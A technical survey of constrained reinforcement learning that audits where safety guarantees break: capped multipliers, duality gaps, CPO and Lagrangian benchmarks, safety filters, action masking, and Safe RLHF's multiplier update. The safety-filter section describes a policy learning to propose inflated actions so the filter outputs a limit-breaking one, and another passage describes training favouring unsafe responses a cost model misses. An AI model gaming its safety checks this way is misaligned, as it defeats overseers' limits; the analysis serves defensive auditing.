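Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) proved a bound of this kind in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. They train classifiers under fairness constraints, such as selecting people from different groups at similar rates, and cap the sum of the multipliers at B. An error rate can't improve by more than 1, so the violation on the training data is at most (1 + 2ν)/B, where ν measures how far training is from equilibrium. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, a group's selection rate could miss its limit by up to about 10 percentage points. Raising B to 100 reduces that to about 1 point but multiplies their bound on the number of training rounds by 100.

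### When training stops short of the optimum

Suppose training ends at a point whose penalized objective is δ above the minimum. The same derivation then gives:

violation ≤ (reward given up by complying + δ) / Λ

For a neural network, δ is usually unknown, and it can grow along with Λ. In the cosine problem, the goal is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The best objective value is 0.866 with the constraint and 0 without it, so a cap of 10 would limit the violation to 0.087 if δ were zero. But gradient descent from x = 1.5 moves to π/2 and stays there, violating the constraint by 0.5, because the penalty's slope, 10 cos x, is too weak near π/2 to overcome the objective's slope. At that point δ is 4.13, almost five times the difference between the two objective values.

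If the cost and reward estimates are accurate, a measured violation above the basic bound is therefore a sign that the optimizer failed. Raising the cap may not help such a run, but a different starting point might.

### Constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap

For any fixed λ, the best value of the Lagrangian is an optimistic estimate of the best feasible result. The duality gap is the difference between the best feasible result and the least optimistic of these estimates. If the gap is zero, some value of λ makes the estimate exact.

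The cosine problem has a gap when the learner has to choose a single x. Its best feasible objective is 0.866, but the least optimistic estimate, at λ = 1, is 0.5. Randomizing over x closes the gap by lowering the best feasible average objective to 0.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy meets every limit with some slack, and the learner can choose any policy. Because reward and cost are linear in visit frequencies, any two policies have a third whose reward and cost are a weighted average of theirs, so the curve of best reward against cost limit is concave. A straight line can touch a concave curve at any point without crossing it, and its slope is the multiplier.

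A neural network can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is proportional to ε, the largest difference between a policy and the network's closest approximation to it. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the multipliers required under slightly tighter limits add up to 4, the discount factor is 0.99 and ε is 0.01. The error is then at most (1 + 4) × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 5, compared with a largest possible total reward of 100. The researchers acknowledge that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so these networks can't approximate every policy closely. For example, a robot that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve can't go left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half.

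The gap stays zero when the multiplier is capped, which makes this theorem easy to misapply. In the toy problem, the estimate for a given λ is 2λ − λ²/4. It peaks at 4, the constrained optimum, when λ = 4. If λ can't exceed 2, the highest estimate is 3. The best penalized objective is also 3 (an objective of 1 plus a penalty of 2). So the gap is zero, but both values now belong to the penalized problem, whose solution violates the limit. A paper could therefore correctly cite the theorem for a capped method whose optimum is infeasible.

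Changing the type of constraint can create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which agents must cope with uncertainty about how their environment behaves, and the gap disappears when that uncertainty is removed. The original theorem therefore doesn't automatically cover a robot trained against the worst of several simulated conditions.

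### Multiplier methods converge

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) introduced RCPO, a widely cited Lagrangian method, and proved two separate results about where training ends. The first is that the policy and the multiplier λ settle at a fixed point, and its proof keeps λ between 0 and a finite maximum, λ_max. The second is that this fixed point is feasible. That proof sets λ_max to infinity and assumes that every local minimum of the cost meets the limit, so a learner that only reduced cost would always end up compliant. If the assumption fails, they write, the constraint is only a "regularizing term" and λ_max sets its maximum strength.

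If the code puts a finite cap on the multiplier, the first result therefore still holds but the second does not, so training may settle above the limit. RCPO's claimed insensitivity to the scale of the reward also depends on a multiplier that can grow as large as necessary.

The assumption about local minima may not be enough even when it holds. In the cosine problem, the only local minimum of the cost is x = 0, which is feasible. But if λ starts at 0 and rises slowly, a run without noise reaches π/2 and stays there however large λ becomes, because λ multiplies the slope of sin x, which is zero at that point. The proof relies on a theorem that gradient descent almost always avoids stopping at such points, but here the reward moves the run to one. Noise in the gradient would probably move it away again.

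The convergence proof also sets conditions on the step sizes. They have to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and the multiplier's has to shrink faster than the policy's. With constant step sizes, the usual choice in practice, λ may hover around a value instead of settling. A learning rate that falls by a fixed percentage at each update causes a more serious problem, because its sum is finite. Suppose the multiplier's rate in the toy problem starts at 0.1 and falls by 10 percent at every update. All the rates together add up to 1 and the excess never exceeds 2, so λ can't exceed 2. It levels off at about 1.6, with x at 2.2, or at 2.9 if the reward is ten times larger. The schedule has turned the constraint into a penalty. (RCPO's robot experiments used a schedule of this type, but it lowered the rate by only one part in a billion per update, too little to matter.)

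RCPO trains the policy on a discounted cost but updates the multiplier using the original constraint. Its feasibility result applies only if every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original limit. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses a similar split for constraints with no useful gradient, such as a limit on the share of positive predictions. The smooth substitute used to train the model must never be lower than the real constraint. Clipping costs for the policy but not for the multiplier can violate both conditions, because clipping understates the most severe costs.

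In tests on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25 percent, RCPO ended between 15.2 and 26.7 percent and slightly exceeded the limit on three robots. On the Walker2d robot, training with no penalty happened to stay within the limit, at 24.6 percent, and earned a reward of 3,364, while RCPO used 25.2 percent and earned 592. A fixed point can therefore be far from the best policy that meets the limit.

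### The average is feasible, but the final model may not be

Many proofs cover the average over training, and so does the earlier bound, which limits the average excess to (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). The bound fails once the multiplier reaches its cap Λ, because further excess is no longer added to λ. In the toy run with Λ = 2 and η = 1, the formula gives 0.002 after 1,000 updates, but the true average excess is about 1.

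Cotter and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that allows for the cap. If R is the cap on the sum of the multipliers, λ̄ is the average of that sum during training, and ε is the distance from equilibrium, the average violation is at most ε/(R − λ̄). With ε = 0.1 and R = 10, the bound is 0.017 when λ̄ = 4 and 1 when λ̄ = 9.9. When λ̄ = R, the denominator is zero, so only the bound based on reward remains.

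Even when a guarantee on the average holds, it applies to a mixture of the intermediate policies from training, and any single policy in that mixture could violate the limit badly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that using the mixture would mean storing every intermediate policy and drawing one at random at deployment.

In the cosine problem, for example, solving for the best x at each update gives π/2 whenever λ is below 1 and 0 whenever λ is above 1. Once λ rises to about 1, x alternates between these two values. The average cost over this phase is 0.5, exactly the limit, but the final model has a cost of either 0 or 1, depending on when training stops. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture never needs more models than the number of constraints plus one. With a single limit, that means two models, which take little storage,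 but one of them may be unsafe every time the system draws it.

The same problem appears in experiments. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. Two modified methods satisfied the constraint, one with slightly less reward.

Lu and colleagues guarantee a single final policy by adding a bonus for random actions and making the multiplier decay. The bonus makes the best policy for each λ unique. The decay normally softens a constraint. With decay strength μ, training settles where the excess equals μλ. In the earlier toy example, μ was 0.1 and λ settled at 3.33, which gives the excess of 0.33. Lu and colleagues make μ proportional to the error they tolerate, so a smaller tolerance gives a smaller excess. They also cap λ, but calculate the cap from the slack of a strictly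 feasible policy.

The drawback is longer training. To halve the error, the paper's fastest method with a single policy update per multiplier update needs roughly 11 times as many gradient evaluations. The theory covers policies stored as tables and a simple log-linear class, so it doesn't extend to a neural network trained with the same stabilizers.

Averaging over repeated runs can also hide violations, as Spoor and colleagues warn. They trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a cost limit of 400 and an ordinary multiplier update. The mean cost over ten runs was 315, but the standard deviation was 191, so some runs may well have exceeded the limit. A developer releases one checkpoint from one run, so that checkpoint's cost is the figure to report.

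### Some tasks have no fixed weight that works

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which knowing the right multipliers doesn't help. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves at random, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the task.

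If fixed weights replace the two requirements, each step at the base earns 1 and each step in a region earns that region's weight.

| Weights | What earns the most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to the base at every chance | The regions get half the time between them and need two-thirds |
| One larger than the other, and at least 1 | Avoiding the region with the smaller weight | That region gets no time |
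| Equal and above 1 | Settling in either region for good | The other region gets almost no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy ties |

The required multipliers are 1 and 1, and there is no duality gap. But at those weights a feasible policy scores no better than any other, so training does not favor it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because tasks with constraints often need a randomized policy, even though a task without constraints always has a best policy that involves no randomness.

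A saturated multiplier is a fixed weight, so the agent can't reliably solve this task while the multipliers are stuck, whatever their value. With both stuck at 0.9, it spends too little time in the regions, and with both at 5, it would settle in one region and neglect the other. A cap of 5 can still work because the multipliers don't have to reach it. They can keep moving around 1, and the agent switches between regions as they do.

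Calvo-Fullana and colleagues base a method on this movement. They give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input, train it on many different values, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. Each multiplier then shows how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. They prove that the long-run average along the agent's actual path meets every requirement with probability 1, and that the agent's reward is close to the best possible. In a test where the agent had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

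An ordinary Lagrangian agent also switches between regions on the simpler task, but it has to relearn its behaviour each time. In one run, the policy changed about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier crossed 1, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. Developers normally freeze the multiplier at deployment, which removes the guarantee for either agent. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows long unsafe periods if safe ones offset them.

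A related approach adds a running record of past cost to the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind that aims to satisfy the constraint in almost every run by making the reward minus infinity once the agent breaks it. The paper's own method uses a bounded penalty instead. This allows its analysis to bound the violation, which is a weaker aim than satisfying the constraint in almost every run.

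### New data and learned costs

The guarantees above describe how well training solves the optimization problem it was given. Whether the limit holds on new data is a statistical question. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for new data adds a sampling error to (1 + 2ν)/B, and for most types of classifier this error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A higher cap or longer training can't reduce it. For a constraint on a particular group, only that group's examples count, so a group with 100 examples in a data set of 10,000 has roughly ten times the sampling error of the whole set.

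They also loosen the training limits by an allowance for sampling error, to avoid ruling out a classifier that truly complies. A developer who needs the limit to hold on new data should tighten the training limit instead. For example, 10 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts meet a limit of 1 percent, but are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.8 percent. If the model trained on those same prompts, the count probably understates the true rate, which is why high-confidence tests use fresh samples. Even those tests assume that users will send similar prompts.

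A constraint on a learned cost model, as in *Safe RLHF*, limits only that model's score. Suppose 8 percent of a chat model's responses are unsafe, and the cost model flags three-quarters of them. Training with a free multiplier then cuts the flagged responses from 6 percent to a limit of 1 percent. If the unflagged ones stay at 2 percent, the true rate is 3 percent, three times the limit, even though training has enforced the constraint perfectly. The true rate could be higher still if the unsafe responses that the cost model misses also earn more reward, because training would then favour them. Raising λ increases the penalty only on responses that the cost model flags.

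For a limit on expected cost, the separate errors add up:

true cost ≤ limit + optimization error + sampling error + cost-model error

The cost-model error is the average amount by which the cost model underestimates the true cost, and it has to be measured on the final policy's outputs. An error measured before training may no longer apply, because training changes which responses the policy produces.

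### Guarantees and what remains of them

| Guarantee | What breaks it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The best solution is feasible | A cap that is too low | Violation ≤ (reward given up by complying)/Λ at the global optimum |
| The violation bound under a cap | Training that ends δ above the optimum | Violation ≤ (reward given up + δ)/Λ, with δ usually unknown |
| There is no duality gap | A limited policy class, or some worst-case constraints | A gap proportional to the network's approximation error, if the network can approximate every policy |
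| Zero gap implies a feasible optimum | A cap below λ* | Zero gap for the penalized problem, whose optimum may violate the limit |
| Training converges to a feasible policy | A finite λ_max, infeasible local minima of the cost, or a multiplier learning rate with a finite sum | Training may settle, possibly above the limit |
| The average over training is feasible | Saturation | Average violation ≤ ε/(R − λ̄), which gives no bound at full saturation |
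| Training settles at the limit | Decay of the multiplier | Training that settles does so with an excess of μλ |
| The final model is feasible | Oscillation | A guarantee for the mixture of checkpoints only |
| The right fixed multiplier gives a feasible policy | Ties between feasible and infeasible policies | Long-run compliance while the multiplier keeps updating |
| The limit holds on new data | Few samples, or a change in the data | The limit plus sampling error, if new data resemble the training data |
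| The limit controls real harm | Errors in the learned cost model | A limit on the cost model's score |

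## Check methods that promise safety at every step

The guarantees discussed so far cover the end of training or an average over it. Some methods go further and promise that every policy during training meets the limit, or that the system corrects or rules out every unsafe action. To check such a promise, an auditor has to find what the proof requires the program to compute and what the code computes instead.

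### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, an algorithm meant to keep every policy close to feasible during training. At each update it solves a small constrained problem:

maximize the average of A_R, subject to J_C + (average of A_C)/(1 − γ) ≤ d and KL ≤ δ

Here A_R and A_C are the advantages of the new policy's actions, and J_C is the current policy's cost. The second condition is TRPO's limit on divergence. It defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be reliable. All the averages use states that the current policy visited, because the program has no data from the new one.

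For a neural network even this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so CPO replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. With Δ as the change in parameters, g and b as the gradients of reward and cost, c as the current excess J_C − d, and H as a matrix that measures divergence, the program solves:

maximize g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

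In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, suppose the trust region limits each step to 0.2. Starting from x = 0.5, CPO moves to 0.7, then 0.9, then 1. The trust region would allow 1.1 on the third step, but the cost constraint stops it at 1. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes g longer but doesn't change the best step, so the path stays the same. CPO computes a new multiplier at every update, without a cap, so as written it passes the scaling criterion.

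If the policy starts at x = 2, it needs a step of −1 to meet the limit, but the trust region doesn't allow a step that long. CPO then ignores reward and takes the longest allowed step that lowers cost at each update, so the policy moves to 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and then 1. The policy violates the limit until it reaches 1, so even an exact version of CPO is safe at every update only if training starts from a feasible policy.

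Like TRPO, CPO uses a backtracking search to shorten any step that goes too far, but it checks the estimated cost as well as the divergence. An auditor should look at what the code does when no shortened step passes, because accepting the last one anyway would mean taking a step that failed the check.

### Where the errors enter

The backtracking search catches errors from the straight-line approximation, but it still relies on states that the old policy visited. A new policy may reach different and more dangerous states. Achiam and colleagues bound the damage from this:

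J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still cites this worst-case bound as CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods, which have no bound on violation during training.

The bound is very loose at practical settings. The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which allows an excess of about 5,600 times ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound is about 560 above the limit. When each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so the bound excludes no policy. With the same ε, limiting the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.00000003, and training would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably meets the limit every time, by adding a penalty for divergence to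 the estimated cost. They used the trust region instead because the penalized update might take steps that are too small.

Sampling error is a separate problem, and the backtracking search can't catch it because the search uses the same samples. With batches of 30,000 steps and episodes of 1,000 steps, CPO estimates the average cost from 30 episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the estimate is typically off by about 5.5, compared with a limit of 25. CPO aims for exactly the limit, so errors in both directions would leave roughly half of its policies over the limit.

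To leave room for estimation errors, Achiam and colleagues tightened the constraint in most of their experiments. They trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and added that probability to the cost. The real cost could then stay below the limit even when the estimate was somewhat wrong.

### CPO against Lagrangian baselines

The first results favoured CPO. One task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay inside a narrower safe zone. A Lagrangian agent roughly met the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. Most of these comparisons included the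 safety margin in the measured cost, but in a separate test, CPO nearly met the real limit even without the margin.

Two years later, Ray and colleagues reported the opposite on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. They divided each algorithm's excess over the cost limit of 25 by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. A score of 0 means no violation, and 1 means as much violation as PPO.

| Algorithm | Final violation | Cost rate over all of training | Final reward |
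|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

The cost rate counts every unsafe step taken during training, so a method with a guarantee at each update should keep it low. CPO's rate was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's final violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO.

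Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to be the cause, because it should push the cost below the limit about as often as above it. Ray and colleagues also left out the network that predicted unsafe states, so they tested CPO without its safety margin. They ran three seeds per task with hand-tuned settings. Achiam was an author of both studies. Since they didn't vary the scale of the reward, the results don't show whether CPO was accepting violations in exchange for reward or failing to control cost.

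### Eight algorithms on industrial problems

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on planning and scheduling problems such as running power stations and blending fuels. It set a cost limit of 25 and evaluated the trained policies over ten episodes. The table gives each algorithm's final cost in three of the eleven case studies and the number of case studies in which it met the limit.

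| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Limit met, of 11 | Compressor maintenance | Blending | Air separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Multiplier | 7 | 19.9 | 190 | 16,019 |
| CPO | Constrained step | 6 | 29.6 | 190 | 25,563 |
| OnCRPO | Lowers cost whenever over the limit, otherwise raises reward | 5 | 25.6 | 200 | 17,706 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained solution, then projection | 5 | 616 | 180 | 11,748 |
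| P3O | Penalty on the violation | 4 | 752 | 270 | 12,625 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Multiplier, reusing old experience | 2 | 11,461 | 33,597 | 28,864 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | Multiplier, reusing old experience | 1 | 11,676 | 32,763 | 13,130 |
| SAC-PID | Feedback controller, reusing old experience | 1 | 11,461 | 33,101 | 16,714 |

CPO did nearly as well as the best Lagrangian method here, so the large gap in Safety Gym doesn't appear everywhere. But no algorithm met the limit in blending, air separation or either of two factory-scheduling problems, where costs ranged from 71 to 84.

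In the blending problem, CPO ended with a reward of zero and a cost of 190, so it wasn't accepting violations in exchange for reward. A conventional optimization solver finds the best plan while meeting every constraint, so feasible plans do exist. Ramanujam and colleagues blame the structure of these problems, in which a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan infeasible, leaving gradient-based methods with little guidance.

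They also counted violations of each constraint separately during training. In blending, CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian quickly stopped breaking the inventory limits but increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. In air separation, these three cut inventory violations to about 9, compared with 16 or 17 for P3O and FOCOPS and 26 or 27 for SAC-Lagrangian. After about 150 rounds of training, they began to miss customer demand occasionally because they had learned not to overproduce. The other five had almost no demand violations, but only because they kept so much stock. A single total would not show these differences, so a developer with several constraints should log each one separately.

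The training log can also mislead. In a power-grid energy storage problem, SAC-PID's violation counts stayed at or near zero during training, but its policy had a cost of 2,122 in the final evaluation. Several SafeOR-Gym environments repair an infeasible action before carrying it out and add a cost for the difference, so a high cost there can mean that the agent kept proposing bad actions, even if the simulated plant never carried them out.

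### Projection methods

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) introduced PCPO, which first takes a step that improves reward and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the limit. It measures nearness by KL divergence or by Euclidean distance between parameters. Finding the true nearest feasible policy would require knowing the cost of every nearby policy, so PCPO uses the same linear estimate of cost as CPO. A single linear constraint with a nonzero gradient can always be satisfied, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step.

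The projection can be a long step, though, and straight-line estimates get worse with distance. Suppose the toy problem's cost were x² instead of x, with the limit still at 1. A straight-line estimate made at x = 2 puts the cost at 1 when x = 1.25, but the true cost there is 1.56. The policy is therefore still over the limit after the first projection, although another update would bring it closer. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares the algorithms on four tasks, PCPO had lower costs and lower rewards than CPO.

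FOCOPS first solves for the best allowed action probabilities as if it could set them freely in every state, then trains the network to match that solution. The match is approximate, so the network can violate a limit that the solution meets. The solution also depends on a multiplier that FOCOPS updates gradually, so an auditor should check whether the multiplier is capped.

Gu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for teams of agents satisfies every constraint at every iteration. The proof uses the largest divergence between the old and new policies in any state, which they acknowledge can be intractable to compute. The proof doesn't cover a program that uses an average over sampled states instead.

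### Safety filters and slack variables

A safety filter checks each action just before the system carries it out. If a model predicts that the action would break a limit, the filter solves a small optimization problem to find the closest action that wouldn't. Sometimes no such action exists, for example when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. The solver would then return nothing, so developers add a slack variable s, which lets the filter exceed the limit at a price:

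minimize (x − p)² + w·s subject to x ≤ 1 + s and s ≥ 0

Here p is the action the policy proposed, x is the action the system takes, s is the slack, and w is the weight on the slack. The solver makes s as small as the constraint allows, so s equals max(0, x − 1). The filter therefore penalizes the violation with weight w, and it enforces the limit only if w is large enough.

For p = 3 this is the toy problem. In general the required weight is 2(p − 1), so it grows as the proposal moves further from the limit:

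| Proposed action p | Weight needed | Action taken with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 18 | 7.5 |

A policy trained with the filter in place can use this to get around it. If the reward is highest at x = 3, the policy can learn to propose 5.5, and the filter will return exactly 3. Clipping the proposals prevents this if the weight is large enough. When p can't exceed 6, any weight above 10 enforces the constraint for every proposal. Some filters square the slack, which leaves some violation at every finite weight, as any quadratic penalty does.

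The required weight also depends on the units. If the program measures the action in units ten times smaller, the proposal of 3 becomes 30, the limit becomes 10 and the required weight rises from 4 to 40. Ray and colleagues warn that methods projecting onto the closest safe action can be sensitive to how the developer defines the actions.

Control engineers solved the weight problem for model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans several steps ahead and carries out the first. A disturbance can push the system into a state from which no plan meets the constraints, so these controllers use slack as well. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) pointed out that slack alone doesn't guarantee that the controller will meet the constraints whenever it can. They showed how to compute a lower bound on the weight. Above that bound, the softened controller produces the same plan as the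 strict one from every state where the strict one has a plan. The weight has to exceed the required multiplier in the worst of those states, so testing the filter in a few typical states isn't enough.

Even when the penalty weight is large enough, the filter enforces the limit only on the motion its model predicts. If the model underestimates how far the car will travel while braking, the filter will let through actions that break the real limit.

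### Forbidden actions

When a system chooses from a list of actions, a developer can forbid some of them outright. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the program converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. In action masking, the program changes the logits of forbidden actions to keep the system from choosing them.

Suppose there are two actions. The allowed one has a logit of 0, and the forbidden one has a logit of 5, which training might later raise to 15.

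| Treatment of the forbidden action | Probability at logit 5 | Probability at logit 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 99.3% | 99.99997% |
| Subtract 10 from its logit | 0.67% | 99.3% |
| Subtract 20 from its logit | 0.00003% | 0.67% |
| Replace its logit with −20 | 0.0000002% | 0.0000002% |
| Remove it from the list | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a fixed amount from a forbidden action's logit works like a penalty. If the action still has a probability of 0.67 percent, the agent takes it about seven times in 1,000 steps. If the action earns a high reward, training raises its logit enough to cancel the subtraction.

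Replacing the logit prevents this because the network's own score for the action no longer has any effect. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that the gradient for the replaced logit is zero. In theory, the action keeps a tiny probability. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adds a large negative number instead, describes the result as only "virtually zero". In practice, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds an action's probability to exactly zero once its logit is more than about 104 below the highest one, so numbers as large as the −10¹⁰ in *Optimizing Navigation And Chemical Application in Precision Agriculture With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) eliminate the remaining probability.

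The methods also behave differently when every action is forbidden. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the mask does nothing. Replacing every logit with the same number makes all the forbidden actions equally likely. *Reinforcement Learning control strategies for Electric Vehicles and Renewable energy sources* (2024) replaces the logits of forbidden actions with negative infinity, which makes the probabilities undefined when every action is forbidden. That usually produces an error, which is safer than silently choosing a forbidden action.

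A mask has to stay in place after training. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) observes that training lowers the scores of allowed actions that turn out badly but does not change the scores of forbidden ones. Without the mask, the network might be more likely to choose a forbidden action than a poor but allowed one.

### Outputs that cannot leave the allowed set

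For continuous outputs, a developer can build the constraint into the network. *HardNet* (2024) adds a final layer that moves any output outside the allowed set back into it. If the constraint is Ay ≤ b, where y is the network's output and A and b may depend on the input, a single formula can do this:

corrected output = y − A⁺ max(0, Ay − b)

A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts an excess in the constraints into the smallest change in the outputs that removes it. Suppose two outputs may add up to at most 1 and the network produces 2 and 1. The excess is 2, so the layer subtracts 1 from each, leaving 1 and 0. Training passes gradients through this layer, so the network learns with the correction in place. Even a very large reward can change only what enters the layer, and the corrected output still meets the constraint.

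With the layer added, the network can still learn any permitted behaviour. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) restates the theorem that if a type of network can approximate any continuous function, the same type with the layer added can approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, which rules out having more constraints than outputs. For example, a single output might have the constraints y ≤ 1 and 2y ≤ 4. The second constraint is redundant, but with both included, the formula maps y = 3 to 1.8, which violates the first. For more general convex constraints, *HardNet* proposes running an optimization solver inside the network, so the output is only as accurate as the solver.

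The layer also has to correct the action after the program draws it. In the CPO experiments, the network produced the average of a bell curve, and the program drew the action from that curve. If a layer only holds the average exactly at the limit, half of the actions will exceed that limit.

Most importantly, the developer has to be able to write the constraint as a known function of the output. This is possible for a limit on a motor's torque, but usually not for a limit on total cost over an episode, because that cost depends on how the environment responds. Ramirez and colleagues prefer projections and specialized architectures to fixed penalties where a problem has suitable structure, but note that in deep learning such structure is often missing or hard to exploit. For example, no simple formula separates a language model's harmful outputs from its harmless ones.

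## A worked audit of language models trained under a safety constraint

Dai, Pan and colleagues presented *Safe RLHF* at the ICLR conference in 2024. The paper suits a worked audit because it includes every step from the safety requirement to the training update. The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts, and trained three successive models, Beaver-v1 to Beaver-v3. Each round used new human judgments to train the reward and cost models.

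### From every response to the average

The first version of the requirement covers every response. If C(y, x) is the cost model's score for response y to prompt x, and a positive score means harmful, the requirement is:

C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y

Dai and colleagues then limit only the average score, to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

This greatly weakens the constraint, even with the tighter limit. In the published plots, most scores lie between −10 and 10. If the safest responses score −10, the average can be −3 even when 70 percent of responses score just above 0. A trained model is unlikely to end up with that distribution, but the constraint allows it.

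Using a cost model in place of human judgment had already weakened the requirement somewhat. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and also ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness. The labels make a score of 0 the boundary between safe and unsafe. A model trained on the rankings alone classified only 55.4 percent of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. With the labels, accuracy was 95.6 percent in the first round and about 85 percent in the next two. So even if every response had scored below 0, some would have been harmful.

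The third step introduces the multiplier λ, which can take any non-negative value. In principle this step preserves the limit on the average, because λ can grow until the average meets it. Whether the average meets the limit in a real run depends on how λ is updated during training.

### How the multiplier moves

The update changes the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

Here α is the multiplier's learning rate, and J_C is the average cost minus the limit, so it is positive when the model violates the constraint. Updating ln λ rather than λ keeps λ above zero. The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, because the derivative of the penalty λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C.

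That extra factor makes a small multiplier very slow. For small steps, each update lowers 1/λ by about αJ_C. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 means lowering 1/λ from 100 to 1. With α = 0.01 and J_C = 1, that takes 99/0.01, or about 9,900 updates. Two simpler rules behave quite differently at the same settings:

| Update rule | Updates from 0.01 to 1 | Updates from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ ← λ + αJ_C | 99 | 900 |
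| ln λ ← ln λ + αJ_C | 460 | 230 |
| ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C (Safe RLHF) | 9,900 | 90 |

The published training curve for Beaver-v1 covers about 300 steps. λ started at 1 in that run, so it avoided the slow climb from a lower value. From 1, a steady excess of 1 doubles λ in about 50 updates.

The penalty can become too weak after a long safe period. Suppose λ has reached 5 and the cost stays 5 below the limit for the next 200 updates. λ falls to about 0.1. If the model then begins to exceed the limit by 1, λ takes about 920 updates to return to 1, which is three times the length of the published curve. A run that stopped before then would end with a weak penalty, even though the method does not cap λ.

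A large multiplier has the opposite problem. The toy problem minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1 and requires a multiplier of 4. With α = 0.04, the value from the second and third rounds, this rule settles at 4. Multiplying the reward by ten raises the required multiplier to 40. Near 40, each update reverses the sign of the error in λ and makes it about 2.2 times as large, so λ never settles. A developer who saw this would have a good reason to add a cap or lower α.

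### A term the multiplier can't outweigh

The policy update divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, which is harmless if the division covers the whole loss. Here it doesn't. Dai and colleagues also train the model to reproduce answers from an ordinary instruction-following data set, to preserve its general abilities, and they add this imitation term after the division. The three weights are:

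- reward: 1/(1 + λ)
- cost: λ/(1 + λ)
- imitation: γ, which was 8, 2 and 1 in the three rounds

As λ grows, the weight on reward goes to zero, so no reward can permanently outweigh the cost. But the weight on cost never exceeds 1, so its weight relative to the imitation term is at most 1/8 in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third.

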